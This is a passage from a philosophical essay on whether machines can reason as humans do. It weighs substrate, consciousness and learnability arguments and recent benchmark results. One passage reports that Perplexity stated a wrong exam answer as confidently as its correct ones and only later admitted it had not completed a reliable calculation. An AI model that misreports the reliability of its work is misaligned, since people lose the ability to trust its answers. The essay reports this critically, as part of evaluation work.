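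If so, nobody could copy a person's reasoning onto a chip like a file. But that wouldn't mean only tissue can reason. Two people have different tissue, yet one can teach the other to follow the same proof. In a passage Poczobut quotes in *Czy świadomość jest niezależna od substratu?*, Thagard allows that some future simulations might be conscious but finds it equally plausible that they won't be, just as simulated ocean waves aren't wet.

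Rosa Cao's argument is harder to answer because it starts from the functionalist's own idea that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. If that is right, the details of the role limit what can play it. Very few materials can serve as the lens of an eye, for example, while a paperweight can be almost anything heavy. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022), Cao calls Putnam's claim of multiple realisability an empirical bet and argues that it now looks less likely to be true, because neuroscientists have found that many kinds of brain activity besides all-or-nothing electrical firing play crucial roles.

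One of her examples is nitric oxide, a gas that neurons use for signalling. Most chemical signals cross from one cell to the next at a synapse, but nitric oxide spreads freely through cell membranes. A silicon part that did everything a neuron does would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Other signalling chemicals, such as dopamine, also act over large areas of the brain. So the surgeon who replaces neurons with chips can't just connect wires where the synapses were, and chips that do everything the neurons did may have to be very like neurons.

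How much this matters for reasoning depends on how finely we have to describe reasoning. The woman who infers that the streets are wet could have made the same inference before or after her morning coffee, or at twenty or seventy, with different brain chemistry each time. If these all count as the same inference, the description must leave out much of the chemistry. Cao could reply that these are small variations within one kind of chemistry, and that a silicon system would be a much bigger change. She could add that human reasoning includes more than the step from premises to conclusion. Tiredness, mood and interest affect which facts come to mind and when a person gives up on a problem, and brain chemistry affects all three.

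That reply is strong if "reason as humans do" means going through the same process in detail, with the same lapses and changes of pace, but much weaker if it means drawing conclusions from premises for good reasons. We don't normally think a person would stop reasoning if she never got tired. So Cao's argument, unlike Seth's positive case, applies directly to reasoning, but it counts mainly against the claim that a machine could closely copy human reasoning.

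### Having a stake in the world

On October 5, 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland detected the moon rising and reported it as a large number of Soviet missiles on their way to the United States. The officers who assessed the threat noted that the system was new, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York, and an attack made little sense. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, told this story in a 1985 paper to show that a computer can follow its program perfectly and still be wrong about the world if its designers' model leaves something out, as this one left out the moon.

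In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Smith divided intelligence into reckoning and judgment. He used "reckoning", Hobbes's word for all reasoning, to mean the calculation and pattern-matching at which computers excel. Judgment is deliberate thought by someone who is committed to getting things right about the world itself and takes responsibility for the result. A person with judgment knows that her picture of a situation is only a picture, and she cares whether it is right. Smith drew on the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn".

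The Greenland story doesn't quite prove that judgment requires caring. The officers avoided a disaster because they had information the computer lacked, such as where Khrushchev was. A computer with access to the news might have drawn the same conclusion. Smith would say that caring leads people to look beyond the readings. That is plausible about people, but a designer could make a system that always checks surprising readings against other evidence.

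Smith's view concerns a commitment to the truth, which can require a person to set her own interests aside. This is different from Seth's idea that living things have "skin in the game" because they must constantly work to stay alive. Judges have to step aside from cases in which they have a personal interest, because that interest makes their reasoning worse. People also reason well about prime numbers, on which nobody's survival depends.

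A machine could easily have a stake of the biological sort, at least in part. A robot vacuum cleaner already returns to its charger before the battery runs out, and Kleiner sees no reason why engineers couldn't build in much more self-maintenance. A commitment to truth is harder to build, but we can describe how a system that had one would behave. It would look for evidence against its own conclusions, give up a convenient answer when the facts were against it, and refuse to claim more than it knew. Anyone who says that a machine could do all this reliably and still not *care* must mean either that it wouldn't feel anything, which makes the objection one about consciousness, or that it would lack some further commitment, in which case the critic needs to say what that commitment is. Smith made his case against the AI of his time and didn't claim that no machine could ever have judgment.

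### Does reasoning need consciousness?

A person can consistently hold that no computer will ever feel anything but that computers can reason. Seth comes close to this position, since he thinks consciousness probably requires life and treats reasoning as something a system does. Chandaria and colleagues, who include Seth, also hold that consciousness and intelligence are independent in principle, but they suspect that the two often occur together because both draw on abilities such as monitoring one's own thinking. Consciousness may sometimes depend on intelligence. Seth suggests that a creature must be able to reason about the consequences of its actions to feel regret rather than just disappointment.

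The combination becomes inconsistent only if reasoning requires consciousness, and several philosophers and scientists think that it does. In the 1990s Searle argued that a mental state must be conscious or able to become conscious. A computer that could never be conscious would then have no beliefs to reason with. Penrose held that genuine intelligence requires understanding and that understanding requires awareness. On Boghossian's account, inferences are steps that a person takes consciously. Smithies rejects Boghossian's taking condition, but argues in *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019) that only consciousness can give anyone justification for a belief. On his view, a creature with no experience might process information very well without being justified in believing any of its conclusions.

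If one of these views is right, any good argument that machines cannot be conscious is also an argument that they cannot reason, or at least cannot reason in a way that justifies their conclusions. The views have some appeal, because when the woman works out that the streets are wet, she seems to *see* that her conclusion follows from her premises, and it is hard to imagine her doing that without any awareness.

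But much of what people call reasoning seems to happen outside awareness. The mathematician Henri Poincaré described struggling with a class of functions and then going on a geological excursion. He hadn't been consciously thinking about mathematics, but as he stepped onto an omnibus, he suddenly became certain that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He attributed the idea to long unconscious work, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could count some of that work as inference if it had the right structure.

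Someone who thinks reasoning requires consciousness can reply that Poincaré had only a hunch, not a proof, until he checked the result at home. Poincaré agreed that the checking had to be conscious. In his experience, unconscious work could supply a starting point, but never the result of a long calculation that only requires applying fixed rules. Such calculation is the part of mathematics that computers do best. Even if he was right that people must do this work consciously, it doesn't follow that machines must.

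## Could people actually build or train such a machine?

The fourth premise of the four-step argument is that people can build a computer that reproduces what the brain does when a person reasons. It would not be enough for such a computer to be possible in principle. Jerry Fodor once remarked that "possible in principle bakes no bread", and that flying pigs are possible in principle too.

Engineers might try to copy a brain in detail or train a system on examples until it behaves as people do. Developers of large language models train their systems, so the best-known argument against the fourth premise is a proof about training.

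### A proof that learning is too hard

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues assume computationalism for the sake of argument, so they accept that some program behaves as people do. They use a proof to argue that nobody could find such a program by learning from human data in any realistic amount of time.

In a thought experiment, an engineer named Dr. Ingenia works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect random, error-free examples of human behaviour, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. Ingenia can also use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

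The standard of success is very low. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, and a person might show 10 of them in a given situation. A program that picks behaviours at random will then pick a suitable one 1% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better. In symbols, the program A must satisfy:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a random situation, Bₛ is the set of things a person might do in it, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. The number n is how many binary digits it takes to describe a situation. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If situations take 100 digits to describe, for example, a margin of 1/100², or one in 10,000, might be enough. Ingenia's method doesn't have to produce a good program every time, as long as its chance of doing so also shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some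 fixed power of n.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the size of the input. When n is 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps would need about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second.

To show that Ingenia's problem is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues compare it with a puzzle that Shuichi Hirahara had proved intractable in 2022. In the puzzle, someone receives examples that each consist of a string of binary digits and a label, 0 or 1. She knows that one of two things is true:

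- Some small, fast program gives the right label every time.
- No program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

She has to work out which. This can be hard, even though the two cases are so different, because labels that follow an exact rule can look random to someone who doesn't know the rule, as the output of a good cipher does.

Now suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could use it to solve the puzzle:

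1. Give the method the puzzle's examples, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh examples.
3. Do this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that none does.

When a perfect program exists, the method will almost certainly find something better than a coin after enough attempts. When none exists, there is nothing better than a coin to find. The method would therefore solve Hirahara's puzzle quickly. Since nobody can do that, Ingenia can't have such a method. (The proof relies on a standard assumption, known as P ≠ NP, which says roughly that some problems have answers that are quick to check but not quick to find.)

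Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system people build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human-like until someone tests it properly. They apply this to reasoning and language as well as to the whole mind. They add that building the parts separately won't help, because anyone who could quickly build and combine the parts would have solved the whole problem quickly.

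### Human behaviour is not just any data

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) points out a gap in this argument. The examples in the story come from human behaviour, but the examples in the proof can come from anywhere. A learning method that solves Hirahara's puzzle has to cope with whatever data the puzzle contains, even if it looks like the output of a cipher, while Ingenia's method has to cope only with data from people. Ingenia's method might therefore work even if it couldn't solve the puzzle, just as someone might be very good at learning human languages but hopeless at breaking codes.

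Human behaviour is also highly structured. A chess player's moves obey the rules of chess, and the scenes people respond to contain objects with edges and surfaces. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn *every* rule from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy supports this with a counterexample. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image recognition. If we replace "human-like AI" with "image recognition in ImageNet", every step of the mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no computer can learn to recognise these images. But neural networks learned to do so in 2012.

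The theorem concerns how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex, whereas ImageNet's photographs have a fixed size. A defender of the theorem could raise this as an objection, but human lives are limited too, and photographs are not simple. A colour picture only 224 pixels square takes about 1.2 million binary digits to store in the usual way, while a page of text takes about 24,000. If the theorem is compatible with computers learning from such pictures, it is hard to see how it could rule out their learning from pages of text.

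The low standard of success was meant to make the theorem stronger, but it also makes it harder to believe that the theorem applies to people. A chatbot's replies to questions are often suitable, whereas random letters almost never are. Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems still fail to meet the standard because they go wrong in a vast number of untested situations, but a system can do that and still perform much better than random letters.

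Repairing the proof would be difficult. Someone would first have to define human behaviour mathematically. They might then look for a part of it that is as hard to learn as a cipher. People can encrypt messages by hand, for instance, and no learner could predict the result without the key. But people can't predict encrypted messages without the key either, so, as Guerzhoy observes, a machine's failure to do so would show nothing interesting about whether it can learn to think.

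A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive biases, a learner's built-in tendencies to try some rules before others. Networks that look for the same small patterns all over a picture learn to recognise images well because such patterns do recur across real images. A different bias might suit human reasoning. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find one, and doesn't claim to have proved that learning human-like behaviour *is* tractable.

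Van Rooij and Guest repeated the original conclusion in a 2026 article for psychologists, which relies on the 2024 theorem and offers no new proof. They say that AI systems "cannot realistically" approximate human thinking in any reliable, general way, which is more than the theorem supports. But they are right that nobody has shown human-level AI to be inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees.

### Minds as complex systems

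Landgrebe and Smith, who are strict materialists, also think that nobody will ever build a machine with general human intelligence, but for a different reason. Their argument, which they first set out in the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), goes roughly like this:

1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. A human being is a complex system.
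3. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
4. Therefore, no computer will have the general intelligence of a human being.

In the technical sense used here, a complex system evolves, its parts affect one another in ways that depend on context, and energy keeps flowing through it so that it never settles into equilibrium. The range of states it can be in may also change. Landgrebe and Smith (2023) say in *Why machines do not understand* that a computer could at best emulate the mind partially, as a weather forecast does the weather.

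One objection to relying on Deutsch's principle is that simulating a brain would require the right equations and the starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, together with the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy. Nobody can measure all that, but brains are too noisy for reasoning to depend on such fine details.

Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of a brain wouldn't be a predictive model of the open environment around it. People lack such a model too, including the woman who concluded that the streets were wet. If a simulation reached her conclusion by the same steps, the lack of that model would be an odd reason to deny that it reasoned.

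They also point out that intoxication and neurological disease disrupt thinking by disrupting only part of the brain, and infer that intelligence needs the whole system. This is good evidence about brains, but it doesn't show that every reasoner must have the same parts, just as a bird's inability to fly with clipped feathers doesn't show that an aeroplane needs feathers.

### "We don't know how" and "nobody ever could"

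William Rapaport, one of the two philosophers who answered the AskPhilosophers question about brains and computers, taught at the same university as Barry Smith. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a review of Landgrebe and Smith's book, distinguishes two things they might mean when they say that we "cannot" model complex systems:

- We know of no mathematical method that would do it.
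- There couldn't be any such method.

Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim, but Rapaport finds that their evidence supports only the first. They compare a machine with general intelligence to a perpetual motion machine, which would break known laws of physics. They also mention the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility. Turing proved that a program that solved it would lead to a contradiction, but Landgrebe and Smith derive no such contradiction for a machine with general intelligence. They say that modelling complex systems would take a bigger advance than the invention of calculus. They cite Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out such an advance, but even great physicists can be wrong about what later mathematicians will invent.

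Rapaport also found that a textbook Landgrebe and Smith cite on complex systems contradicts them. In it, Thurner, Hanel and Klimek reject the idea that complex systems are inherently incomprehensible, and call them "algorithmic".

Rapaport's other objection is that a model can be adequate without being perfect. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability a mathematical proof would give, which human drivers don't have. They complain that a machine might miss a pun or answer a cry for help with a routine question, but people under pressure do that too. Rapaport compares their argument to saying that we can reach the moon only by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough.

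One of the book's predictions has held up poorly. It said that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to give replies that suit a conversation as a whole. In July 2023, Rapaport wrote that ChatGPT arguably gave such replies, though he denied that it understood them.

The machine they consider would also have to do more than the one in the four-step argument. It would have to match people in general, including in practical skills that people use without thinking, such as those needed to help carry a sofa downstairs. They say no training data for these skills could ever exist. Even if they are right, a machine without these skills might still be able to follow a proof.

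### Learning in a changing world

Nobody has to write down equations for a brain to train a neural network, because a computer sets the parameters. Landgrebe and Smith agree that a trained network is a huge mathematical model that no human wrote. They must therefore show that training can't find an adequate model either.

Many argue that a neural network could at least represent intelligent behaviour, and cite the universal approximation theorem, versions of which George Cybenko and others proved in the late 1980s. According to the theorem, for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any permitted error ε > 0, there is a network g with a single layer of units between its input and output such that |f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every input x in that range. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, from what a person perceives to what she does, then a large enough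 network can approximate it as closely as we like.

Landgrebe and Smith have three replies. The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it. It covers a bounded range of inputs, but people keep encountering new kinds. It also assumes a fixed function to approximate, but a person may respond differently to the same remark on different days.

The last reply is the weakest, because the input can include what happened in between. How a chess player answers a move also depends on the rest of the game. But they are right about training. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) likewise treats the theorem as moving the question from what networks can represent to what they can learn. Guerzhoy finds that many arguments against language models, including some that seem to be about something else, are ultimately claims about learning.

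Landgrebe and Smith's own claim about learning depends on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. For example, one person who rolls a die 10,000 times will get an average of about 3.5, and so will 10,000 people who roll it once each.

They illustrate the opposite with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average of the two is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so her expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what she had, a loss of about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

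Both figures are correct. Suppose four players start with $100 each, and each gets a different one of the four possible sequences of two rounds. They finish with $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, which is 5% growth per round, but three of the four players have lost money. After 100 rounds, the average over all possible sequences is about $13,150, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. A few enormous fortunes account for nearly all of the average.

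The connection with machine learning is as follows. In training, a computer tries to minimise the average error on n past examples:

(1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the system's answer to example i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and the loss measures how far apart they are. According to standard learning theory, a system that does well on enough of these examples will also do well on new ones if both come from the same probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so future cases will never come from the same distribution as past ones. If so, a low training error does not guarantee that the system will do well in the world.

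The gamble doesn't support this conclusion. It is non-ergodic, but its rule never changes. A learner who recorded the multipliers instead of the players' wealth would soon discover that 1.5 and 0.6 come up equally often, which is all there is to learn. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that so simple an example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. The difficulty for a learner comes from a world whose patterns change, and a process can be non-ergodic even if its patterns stay the same.

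The world changes, which is a real problem for machine learning because a trained system is then no longer guaranteed to work. It may still work, though, since some patterns last much longer than others. A doctor's training often helps her treat a new disease because the patient's heart and lungs still work in familiar ways. The inference from "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "it rained" to "the streets are wet" is valid everywhere. How well a trained system copes with change therefore depends on which patterns it has learned, and we have to test it to find out.

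People also have to learn from the past in a changing world. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond well to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. But if a physical brain can cope without a guarantee, the lack of a guarantee can't be what prevents a computer from coping, so they need some other difference between brains and computers. Rapaport asks whether they think people have a mysterious, vitalistic ability, and as strict materialists they can hardly say yes. They could say that no program can reproduce the way the brain copes, but then they would be objecting to the second premise and would need evidence that the brain does something non-computable.

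Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines won't be able to cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is false, because computers have produced new proofs, and a new proof is such a sequence. They could answer that mathematics has fixed rules and life doesn't. That claim is more plausible, but it is compatible with machines doing one of the most demanding kinds of human reasoning.

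### What evolution achieved without a plan

At one time, nothing on Earth could reason. Natural selection then produced people, without a model of a brain or any aim of producing one. So if physicalism is true, a physical process can turn matter that doesn't reason into something that does, without anybody understanding how.

We may not need to understand reasoning before we can make something that reasons. Farmers bred better cattle for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said in 1977, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism* (Herzog, Doerig and Sachse, 2023) argues that even if physicalism is true, complexity might make it impossible to explain the mind in terms of the brain. If so, people might build a reasoning machine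 and never be able to explain it.

Evolution made reasoners from living cells, so people could perhaps make a reasoning machine in the wide sense of the word. This argument applies to computers only if the second and third premises are also true. Evolution also took billions of years and took place across a whole planet, so its success doesn't show that engineers will succeed soon.

The fact that evolution produced human reasoning also doesn't tell us how likely it was to do so. Even if reasoning beings arose on only one planet in a trillion trillion, they would still find that they had arisen. Octopuses are some evidence against such extreme luck, because they evolved large brains and flexible behaviour separately from us, and we would have been here to ask the question even if they hadn't. But octopuses don't do some kinds of human reasoning, such as proving theorems, and the last steps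 to human reasoning may have been the unlikely ones.

Guerzhoy argues that evolution poses a problem for physicalists who believe it is computationally intractable to produce beings with human-level language. He says they must accept either that P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, or that something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This omits a third possibility, which his own reply to van Rooij and colleagues suggests. As *10 quick takes about AGI* explains, a proof that a problem is intractable in this sense rules out a fast method that works in every case, but a particular case may have regularities that make it much easier. Evolution had to produce reasoners in only one world, and that world may have been one of the easier cases.

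Children are better evidence about learning than evolution is. A child learns to talk and draw conclusions within a few years, from far less language than developers use to train a language model. Since van Rooij and colleagues grant that the mind works by computation, they have to accept that some computational process learns human-like behaviour in a reasonable time. They could reply that a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped for the task. That is a good reply, but it changes the question from whether learning can work to how to find a suitable starting point.

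No one has proved that engineers can't build such a machine. Unlike evolution, they can choose which abilities to select for, discard a bad design in an afternoon instead of waiting a generation, and train their systems on written examples of human reasoning.

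## How close are today's machines to human reasoning?

On problems with definite, checkable answers, the best language models now do about as well as human experts. South Korean students spend years preparing for the national university entrance exam, which has new questions every November. In The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026), a reporter gave the latest questions to three AI systems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 74 questions in mathematics and English reading correctly, apparently in less than five minutes. The free version of Perplexity got 71 right and left two blank that required reading a chart or graph. The free version of ChatGPT got every English question right but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics. The systems ran with different settings, so their scores aren't a fair comparison.

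Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, set a much harder test. They asked specialists in theoretical physics for problems from current research with unpublished answers that were easy to check but hard to guess, and collected 50. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring field much longer. All are "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a researcher adapts a known technique to a new case, and none is an important open question.

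One problem is to calculate the Page time of a certain kind of black hole, roughly when information starts to come back out of it. A published paper solves a similar problem in five dimensions. The solver has to rework the paper's equations for four dimensions and write a program to solve them numerically, taking care near the points where they break down. One of the paper's authors took about a day to do this. Two of the weaker AI systems used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, which is the mistake we would expect from a system that only finds the closest match in what it has read.

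The systems got no hints from people, but they could search the web and run programs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, at an average cost of less than $3 each, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Several of Astra's correct answers at first seemed wrong, until the specialists checked and found the errors in their own solutions. The one problem that no system solved was to find an equation that produces a given curve. The person who set it had started from the equation, which is the easier direction.

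Without web access, Astra and Opus each solved 46. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. But the literature didn't contain the answers, so Astra is more like a physicist who knows the formulas by heart than like the pupil who copies 391 from an answer sheet.

The test has limits. Chandra and colleagues ran each system only once with web access and once without, and they graded only the final answers. Some specialists had used AI tools to work out their solutions, so a few answers may have leaked. Research also requires choosing which problems are worth solving, and in their experience AI systems are much weaker at that.

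### Has the model seen the question before?

Chandra and colleagues wanted unpublished problems because a published one may appear, with its answer, in a model's training text. Researchers call this contamination. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. OpenAI's GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. A system that was working the answers out should have done equally well on both sets, unless the later problems were harder.

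New questions rule out the simplest kind of contamination, but they may still be very similar to old ones. Developers also have a commercial reason to train their models on material that resembles well-known tests. Students do much the same with past papers. That doesn't show that they can't reason, but it makes their marks weaker evidence that they can.

Mitchell adds that exams for people rest on assumptions that may not hold for machines. We know from long experience that someone who passes a bar exam can probably also do other things a lawyer has to do, partly because nobody passes by memorising a large part of the internet. We can't assume that a model's exam results predict its other abilities in the same way.

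### The case that machines already match us

Some academics think that the evidence was already sufficient before either of these tests. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February comment article in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models have general intelligence. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they require breadth, meaning ability in many areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. They don't require perfection, mastery of every subject or a humanlike way of working, since no person is perfect or good at everything and the human brain is only one kind of system that can think.

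They sort the evidence into three tiers:

- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal results at international olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues say that the best models have reached the first two tiers. Hardly any human reaches the third, so it can't be a condition of human-level intelligence. Johnson mentions a 2025 experiment relevant to the first tier, in which people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans.

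Chen and colleagues think we should judge whether machines are intelligent in the same way we judge whether other people are. We observe what people say and which problems they solve, without looking inside their heads, and intelligence is the best explanation of what we observe.

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes replies to several objections to the view that language models are intelligent. One objection is that models have no body. The reply is that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. Another objection is that models don't set their own goals, and the reply is that an oracle that spoke only when questioned could still be intelligent. The replies accept that models make things up, but add that people also have false memories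 and assert them confidently. They also accept that a model needs far more examples than a child does, but point out that a chess master who took ten years to master the game plays no worse than one who took a single year.

The reply about bodies is convincing as far as reasoning is concerned, since nobody thinks that being unable to walk made Hawking reason less well. But it fits badly with the definition. As Daniel Story pointed out on Daily Nous, some of what people do with their minds involves moving around, so a disembodied alien might be intelligent and still fall short of doing almost everything we can.

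The reply about making things up is weaker. A philosophy professor answering a question outside her field usually knows she may be wrong, and she tends to be less sure of the answers she gets wrong. In the Korean exam, Perplexity got one question wrong, about the area of a triangle inside a hexagonal prism. It presented that answer just like its others, and reported only afterwards that it hadn't completed a reliable calculation. People sometimes bluff too, but a reasoner who can't tell a result from a guess lacks a useful ability.

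Chen and colleagues also answer the objection that models lack a "world model", an inner representation of how things are. They say that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Searle would disagree, because the man in the Chinese room could also answer such questions by following rules. Their reply therefore assumes, without argument, that Searle was wrong.

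### What else could explain the right answers?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied on Daily Nous that an inference to the best explanation has to take account of everything we know. A quick look at an apple in a grocery store is enough to tell that it grew on a tree, but it would no longer be enough if we learned that a large team had spent years making imitation fruit. Similarly, he thinks we can reasonably infer intelligence from a person's conversation, but not from the same words when we know that engineers built the speaker to produce them. He adds that an enormous look-up table, like the one Block described, could give all the right answers without any intelligence.

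Maudlin is right that background knowledge makes behaviour weaker evidence about machines than about people. But how much weaker depends on whether another explanation fits what the machine does. A table of answers can't explain Astra's results in physics, because the answers weren't available to put in a table. Lucky guessing can't explain them either, because the answers were things like long decimal numbers.

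*Nature* also published a letter in reply, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*. In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of lowering the standard. They say "artificial general intelligence" originally meant flexible competence that carries over to new situations, and that high test scores are not enough to establish it. They mention a 1964 experiment in which Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. The birds could then sort photographs they had never seen, but nobody takes this to show that pigeons can reason flexibly about people.

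Their best evidence comes from a 2025 study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings were often the same. But where the evidence was thin or mixed, people often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to give a confident rating, even when the material included explicit statements of uncertainty. Comparing what affects the ratings, as well as the ratings themselves, is a good way to test whether a machine reasons as people do. The results count against a close match in method, at least for the models tested.

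Some of the letter's other complaints are out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that models struggle with long chains of reasoning, but many of the physics problems Astra solved would take an expert most of a day.

Mitchell worries about systems that get the right answer for the wrong reason. In 2018, researchers reported on a neural network that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. It was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because doctors more often include one when a lesion worries them. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she also discusses Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with his hoof. A psychologist found that Hans gave the right answers only when he could see someone who knew them, and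 that he stopped tapping when that person unconsciously relaxed.

Neither case shows that we have to look inside a system to catch it taking a shortcut. The psychologist exposed Hans by having people ask questions they couldn't answer. Mitchell wants AI researchers to adopt controls of this kind from psychologists who study babies and animals. The physics test includes such a control almost by accident. When Astra disagreed with the specialists and turned out to be right, it can't have been picking up cues from people who knew the answer, because nobody knew it yet.

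### The puzzles in "The Illusion of Thinking"

A dispute from 2025 shows how easy it is to mistake some other problem for a failure of reasoning when testing a model. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested models that write a long chain of thought before they answer. The tests used four puzzles that can be made harder in small steps. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player must move a stack of discs from one peg to another, with a third peg to help. She may move only one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 discs take 31 moves, 8 take 255 and 10 take 1,023.

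On the easiest puzzles, models did at least as well without a chain of thought, but on harder ones it helped. Beyond a level of difficulty that differed for each model, models got almost nothing right with or without it. Close to that level, they also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of room for longer ones. Giving the models a method for solving the puzzle, so that they only had to follow it, didn't help. The researchers suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

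Critics soon found problems with the test. In one of the four puzzles, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with another's agent unless her own agent is also there. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution. Shojaee and colleagues had included these unsolvable versions and counted them as failures by the models. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticises the use of unsolvable puzzles.

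The *Comment* also objects to marking an answer wrong for a single mistake. If a model gets each token right with probability p, its chance of writing T tokens without a mistake is pᵀ. For 10,000 tokens, that is about 37% if p is 0.9999, and less than 0.005% if p is 0.999. A model could therefore have the right method for solving the puzzle and still score close to zero. Some answers would also exceed the 64,000-token limit. At ten tokens a move, the solution for 13 discs would need about 82,000.

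These objections explain only part of the result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models, also failed the river puzzle with just three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that its training data contained few examples of this puzzle. If so, this failure is more damaging than the collapse on very long puzzles, because it suggests that the model depended on familiar cases. But many people also find the river puzzle hard, and few could write out 1,023 moves without an error.

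All the models in this dispute date from early 2025 or before, and they had to write out every move, although a program of a few lines can solve the Tower of Hanoi for any number of discs. The systems in the physics test could write and run programs, as a sensible person would if asked for a thousand moves. They also completed long calculations and got the right answer. The 2025 failures, whatever their cause, are therefore poor evidence of a barrier that today's models can't get past.

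### Easy questions that models get wrong

Current models still make mistakes on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 such questions, in families of four similar ones, some in words and some with pictures. One requires counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Another requires naming the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The researchers, who work at Google, chose questions that are easy to explain and solve, and where a leading model's failure would be surprising.

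On a single try, the five best of the 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right every time, across repeated tries and similar questions, the average for those five fell to 86%.

Much of that fall is simple arithmetic, since a system with a 97% chance of being right each time will be right four times running only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89). Each of the top five models succeeded at least once in every family, so their mistakes look more like lapses than gaps in what they can do. If a model could never answer certain questions, its mistakes would keep falling on the same few families, and the stricter score would be close to the ordinary one.

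People who answer hundreds of easy questions will also misread a few, and they may well do worse when they are tired. But a person who can do physics research doesn't usually have trouble counting mugs, so people would find that combination strange.

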